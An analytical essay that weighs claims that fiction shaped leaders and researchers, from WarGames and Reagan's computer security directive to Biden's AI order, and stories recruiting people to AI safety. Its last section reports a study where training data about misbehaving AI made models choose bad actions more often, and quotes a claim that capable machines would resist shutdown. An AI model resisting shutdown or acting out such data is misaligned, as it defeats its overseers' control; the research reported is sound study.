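The dates don't establish whether Reagan's question prompted the rewrite of the directive. The group met twelve weeks after the screening, soon enough to be responding to his question. But the directive came from the previous administration, and Reagan's officials would probably have replaced it eventually.

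The film may have had more influence on what the new directive covered. The CIA official singled out the addition of computers as the significant change, and *WarGames* is about a computer. But the NSA wrote the draft and had run a computer security centre for the Pentagon since 1981, so it had its own reasons to include computers. When CIA staff (1984) listed the consequences of a later draft, they worried about how much power it gave the NSA over other agencies' equipment and budgets.

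In 1985 testimony titled *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the directive in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee's report on computer security. That suggests something similar would have come without *WarGames*, though the film may have influenced the subcommittee too. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that committees working on the first federal laws against hacking watched clips from the film at their hearings.

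Several of the people who tell this story gain from it. Kaplan's article appeared about a week before his book on the history of cyber warfare. The screenwriter Lawrence Lasker, whose parents were friends of the Reagans, arranged the Camp David screening himself. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the film's hero, told MEL Magazine that the film led both superpowers to take more of their systems offline and put more people in control of them, but he offered no evidence.

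Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with Reagan, denies that films influenced the president's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, but his denial doesn't cover computer security. He had written in The Washington Times (2018) that the film reinforced Reagan's fear of nuclear war but didn't change his thinking. A loyal aide might want to play down films' influence on a president, but Weinberg has also published a book about Reagan's film evenings and would gain from a more dramatic story.

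The evidence best supports the modest claim that the film drew a president's attention to a danger specialists had understood for sixteen years. It may also have hastened or widened a policy that would probably have come in some form anyway. Ware had advised the screenwriters, assuring them that officers who wanted to work from home left a way into the military's computers. Congress later passed a law overriding the NSA's new authority.

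The directive also dealt with interception and break-ins, whereas the greater danger in the film is that a computer will launch the missiles. James Hartinger, the general in charge of the real command centre, told the writers he liked their message about keeping humans in the loop, but there is no good evidence that the film changed policy on that point.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Harms writes that Joe Biden "reportedly grew concerned about AI after watching Mission: Impossible". The report came from the Associated Press on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that he and the president had watched *Dead Reckoning Part One*, a film about an AI called the Entity, at Camp David. According to Reed, if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

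This claim does well on the first test, because a witness described the screening within months. But Reed allowed that Biden may already have been worried, and Harms's version omits that qualification. Reed also had a stake, since he was helping to lead the White House's work on AI and was presenting its main result that day.

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* is very unlikely to be the reason President Biden issued his 2023 executive order on AI. The film came out in July 2023, after the White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May and Biden had met AI researchers in San Francisco in June. The order's detailed provisions, such as a duty to report the training of any model that used more than 10^26 computing operations, owed nothing to the film's plot about a stolen key and a rogue program. The film may have made Biden more interested in work his staff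 were already doing.

### Elon Musk and the Culture novels

In a 2026 column for *The Free Press*, the historian Niall Ferguson described an interview in which Elon Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* that his ideas about the impact of AI came from Iain M. Banks. Banks's Culture novels depict a society so rich that nobody needs money.

Older records confirm that Musk admires Banks, but not that Banks gave him his ideas about AI. In 2015 Musk's company SpaceX named two of its landing platforms after spaceships in Banks's novels. In 2014 Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared building it to summoning a demon (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*). The Minds that govern Banks's society are benevolent, so that fear must have come from somewhere else. The novels are a more likely source of Musk's more hopeful view, in which machines do all the work.

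Musk also has a stake in that half. He sells AI and is developing humanoid robots, and a future in which such machines make everyone rich is a good advertisement for them. He would have reason to describe such a future even if he had never read Banks. According to Harms, Musk has also credited Douglas Adams and Isaac Asimov with shaping his philosophy. He may therefore be choosing whichever author suits the conversation.

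### Scientists and inventors

Harms lists inventors who took ideas from stories. Jack Cover named the Taser after a fictional inventor, using the initials of "Tom A. Swift's Electric Rifle". He therefore knew the book, but the name doesn't prove that he needed it to invent the device.

The physicist Leo Szilard is a stronger case. He had read *The World Set Free* (1914), the novel in which H. G. Wells coined the term "atomic bomb". He said it impressed him greatly but that he regarded it as fiction. In 1933, after Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, Szilard set out to prove him wrong and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

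In March 1934, Szilard sent some pages of Wells's novel to the industrialist Hugo Hirst, with a letter suggesting that writers might prove better forecasters of atomic energy than scientists. The novel taught Szilard no physics, and the physics would have come without Wells, because chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938 for unrelated reasons. Wells's influence is clearer in how Szilard handled his idea. Before anyone had observed a chain reaction, he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty, and he later explained that he had wanted it kept secret because he knew from Wells what a chain reaction could mean.

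### Stories that recruit people to AI safety

Several people who work on AI safety have told Harms that *Crystal Society*, his novel about a robot that hides the separate minds inside it, first alerted them to the danger. One reader of his essay replied that the series was a major reason for their concern because it explained a few important concepts and led them to Nick Bostrom's work. This account is believable, but people who write to an author mostly liked the book, and Harms hears little from readers who finished it unaffected.

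*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is much better known. In this very long fan fiction, Harry studies magic as a scientist would. It isn't about AI, but it introduces readers to a style of reasoning and to the community around Yudkowsky, which constantly discusses AI risk. Harms names three researchers who have credited it with drawing them towards work on existential risk: Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász.

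There are two rough estimates of the novel's reach. At a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, participants looked for a question that would split them evenly, and the first that did was whether they were there because of the novel. In *When can Fiction Change the World?*, a writer who earns a living from variations on *Pride and Prejudice* guesses that the novel recruited about half of LessWrong's users. The agreement between the two is weak evidence, because the reunion included only people keen enough to attend and the second figure is a guess.

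Harms himself wrote that the novel was arguably more important to that community than the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, but he expressed doubt about that comparison in a footnote. He came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and he sees no clear tendency either way in what people tell him about how they got involved. He still in effect calls the novel hugely influential, describing its consequences as innumerable.

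The second test matters most here. Suppose 500 people in a field of 1,000 say the novel brought them in, and 60% of them would have arrived anyway through friends, essays or the news. The novel then added 200 people, which is a lot for a small field but far fewer than 500. Nobody knows the real percentage, but it has probably risen since ChatGPT appeared, because people now have many more ways to hear about AI risk.

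*When can Fiction Change the World?* reviews research on how novels and films affect politics and finds that they rarely convert opponents. Sceptics seldom read climate fiction, and those who do keep their opinions. Effects also fade. A year after psychology students read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a nonfiction book about food, their views were mostly back in line with those of other students. Fiction seems to be better at strengthening the commitment of people who already half agree and bringing them together.

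Claims that fiction recruited researchers are more plausible than claims that a novel changed public opinion, because a few hundred career changes can substantially grow a research field, while a mass movement needs many voters. A community can also give recruits friends and jobs, which may keep them involved after a book's novelty wears off. But a field that recruits through one author's fiction may end up with people who share that author's assumptions.

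### Harms's case for fiction as a teaching tool

Harms thinks writers with technical knowledge should try to explain AI through fiction. Few people understand what happens inside a chatbot or what one might be able to do in a few years, and he finds almost no stories based on current technology. He argues that plots hold attention, details make stories convincing, and fiction makes readers less defensive. His novel *Red Heart* contains several kinds of Chinese communist, and he could explore their views without wanting to refute them because they were only characters, whereas he would have looked for mistakes in an essay defending the same views. Stories also work through humour and excitement, which move more people than statistics do.

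Harms warns that most of these powers work equally well for falsehood. Films have taught people that silencers make guns quiet and that a knock on the head is harmless. He worries more about errors that readers don't notice, especially in psychology and economics, where stories teach that every environmental disaster comes from corporate greed and every rebel is fighting a tyrant. The danger and the opportunity are both greatest in subjects, such as AI, where readers know too little to object. He concludes that a good story should leave people better at predicting what will really happen.

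That standard is demanding but measurable, though Harms doesn't report that anyone has tested a novel against it. He published the essay on the day his novel *Red Heart* came out, so he had a commercial interest in the argument. Some of his reasons are also weaker than others. Wimmer and colleagues' hostile readers were, if anything, more likely to avoid the stories about refugees, so readers' defences may operate before they open the book. The warning that fiction can mislead has better support than the claims for its benefits, since psychologists have repeatedly shown that readers pick up false facts from stories.

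### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Fiction might also influence leaders even if no single book or film does. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and society, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring. Many people must share the vision, institutions must build it into their budgets, laws and plans, and leaders must act it out in speeches and ceremonies. One example is the American idea of space as a frontier. Novels and films can supply its images, but a vision becomes an imaginary only when institutions adopt it.

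Jasanoff's definition covers futures that people want. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) extends it to futures that people fear and compares three groups, using one text from each.

| Group and text | Future | What should be done |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's nonprofit | Misaligned AI destroys humanity | Governments agree on an "off switch" |
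| Accelerationism: *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology brings abundance | Governments keep out of the way |
| Critical AI scholarship: the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute | AI deepens existing inequality | Communities decide what to build, and can refuse |

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three present the future as fixed unless people follow the prescribed remedy, and that this narrows the choices governments consider. They find similar assumptions in policy. In their view, the computing threshold in Biden's order equates more computation with more danger, and the European Union's AI Act relies on officials being able to sort systems by risk in advance. They would prefer rules that change as evidence about actual harm comes in.

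Oldenburg and Papyshev's charge of determinism is partly unfair, since a warning that something terrible will happen unless people act also implies that people can prevent it. One text per group is a small sample. Most importantly, they acknowledge that they don't know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. A computation threshold could come from an apocalyptic story, or equally from officials who needed something they could measure before a model was finished.

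Bareis and colleagues give a better-documented example. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament. The record dates from the time, and her words match the statement's. But the statement came from scientists and executives, and no similar record links them to a novel.

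Bareis and colleagues also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many defined AI by comparison with humans, and that a considerable number tied loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness. Both are old themes of science fiction, but the review can't show where the papers got them. The researchers conclude that such papers neglect infrastructure, politics and the power of large companies. The review covers only journals and papers in two academic databases, while much of the technical work on AI safety appears elsewhere.

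The two studies disagree about Andreessen. Bareis and colleagues say his ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat him as that agenda's leading opponent, which fits his manifesto much better. If scholars disagree about which side he took, it will be hard to trace which story influenced which law.

### Do companies profit from the old stories?

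*Prospect* published a sharper version of the complaint in 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. The magazine's critic asked why journalists had scrutinised such claims so little, and argued that the industry had capitalised on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, from *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* to *The Terminator*.

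According to this argument, the stories have taught the public to expect a machine with superhuman powers, so a company that warns of extinction is also claiming that its product is extraordinarily powerful and that only the geniuses who built it can be trusted to control it. Journalists then ask those people how dangerous AI is and ignore linguists, cognitive scientists and others who doubt that the machines are anything like minds. The critic also makes the familiar objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

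The argument explains why a company might tolerate such warnings and why a reporter might find them easy to believe, but it doesn't explain everyone who gives them. Coxon had left the company, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that he left before his equity vested. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies from building superintelligence, and doing so would destroy the most valuable part of the business. Their own interests, including a book and a nonprofit that depends on donors, don't coincide with the industry's.

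*Prospect*'s critic partly concedes the point by suggesting that the industry's leaders now believe their own myth. If they do, the charge of cynical marketing fails, and the remaining dispute, a reasonable one, is over whose expertise counts. People who train language models have no special authority on consciousness or on how societies respond to new technology, but they may know more than most about what the systems do in tests. Whether a warning is profitable also has no bearing on whether it is true, just as a company that sells smoke alarms can be right about the risk of fire.

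### Commissioned stories

If the available stories mislead people, one remedy is to fund different ones. The Future of Life Institute has done this, according to Scientific American. Its Worldbuilding Competition asked multidisciplinary teams to invent futures with friendly AI. In one, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another, people belong to digital nations without territory. The institute also helped to set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest with Hollywood, Health & Society, which works with television writers. The winning script of the first contest, in 2022, is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally until a rare murder unsettles the residents. In another script, AI moves heavy industry off the planet. The institute was also preparing a free worldbuilding course and scenario maps for writers to turn into stories.

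Javorsky, who directs this work, argues that people can't steer towards a future they haven't imagined. Vicsek and Pinter found this lack of imagined futures among students in Budapest. Supporters also cite an M.I.T. Media Lab experiment in which people who expected a manipulative chatbot treated it accordingly, and its replies came to match. But the researchers had told participants what to expect, so the experiment is evidence about expectations, not about films.

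*Scientific American* reported the scripts' premises and the contest's prizes but no measure of what any audience came to believe. The closest evidence is discouraging, because the film about a robot carer didn't clearly make students more willing to use such a robot. A script also can't affect an audience it never reaches, and winning a contest doesn't guarantee that anyone will film it.

Kirby told MEL Magazine that the scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) wanted people to stop laughing at the idea of an asteroid striking the Earth, and he credits the films with prompting public hearings. But Congress had already asked NASA in the early 1990s to study how to find dangerous asteroids, and astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994.

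*When can Fiction Change the World?* describes a campaign that may be a better model, in which a Harvard professor persuaded television producers to include designated drivers in their programmes. That campaign asked viewers to do one simple thing, whereas a story about a town where AI treats everyone equally doesn't tell them what to do or how the town got its AI. The same author warns that audiences discount a story when they notice it is trying to persuade them, and teenagers mocked anti-drug messages for that reason. Hopeful stories can also mislead, and by Harms's standard a script in which AI simply works is no better than one in which it simply rebels.

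### Fiction as training text

Stories might also influence AI systems themselves. Developers train language models on text that includes fiction about murderous AI, and some people fear that the models learn to behave like the villains. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported a controlled test that trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose bad actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. The further training that companies use to make chatbots helpful weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards and the added documents were not novels, so the result makes the fear credible but doesn't show how much *The Terminator* contributes. In the comments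 on an article in Transformer, a newsletter about AI, a science-fiction writer objected that capable machines would seek power and resist being switched off anyway, because both help with almost any goal. Another reader preferred to flood the internet with stories about benevolent AI. Both could be right, since text could influence how today's chatbots behave while the incentives the writer describes matter more in systems that plan far ahead. If so, stories about benevolent AI would be an easy precaution, but they would not remove the danger from those incentives.
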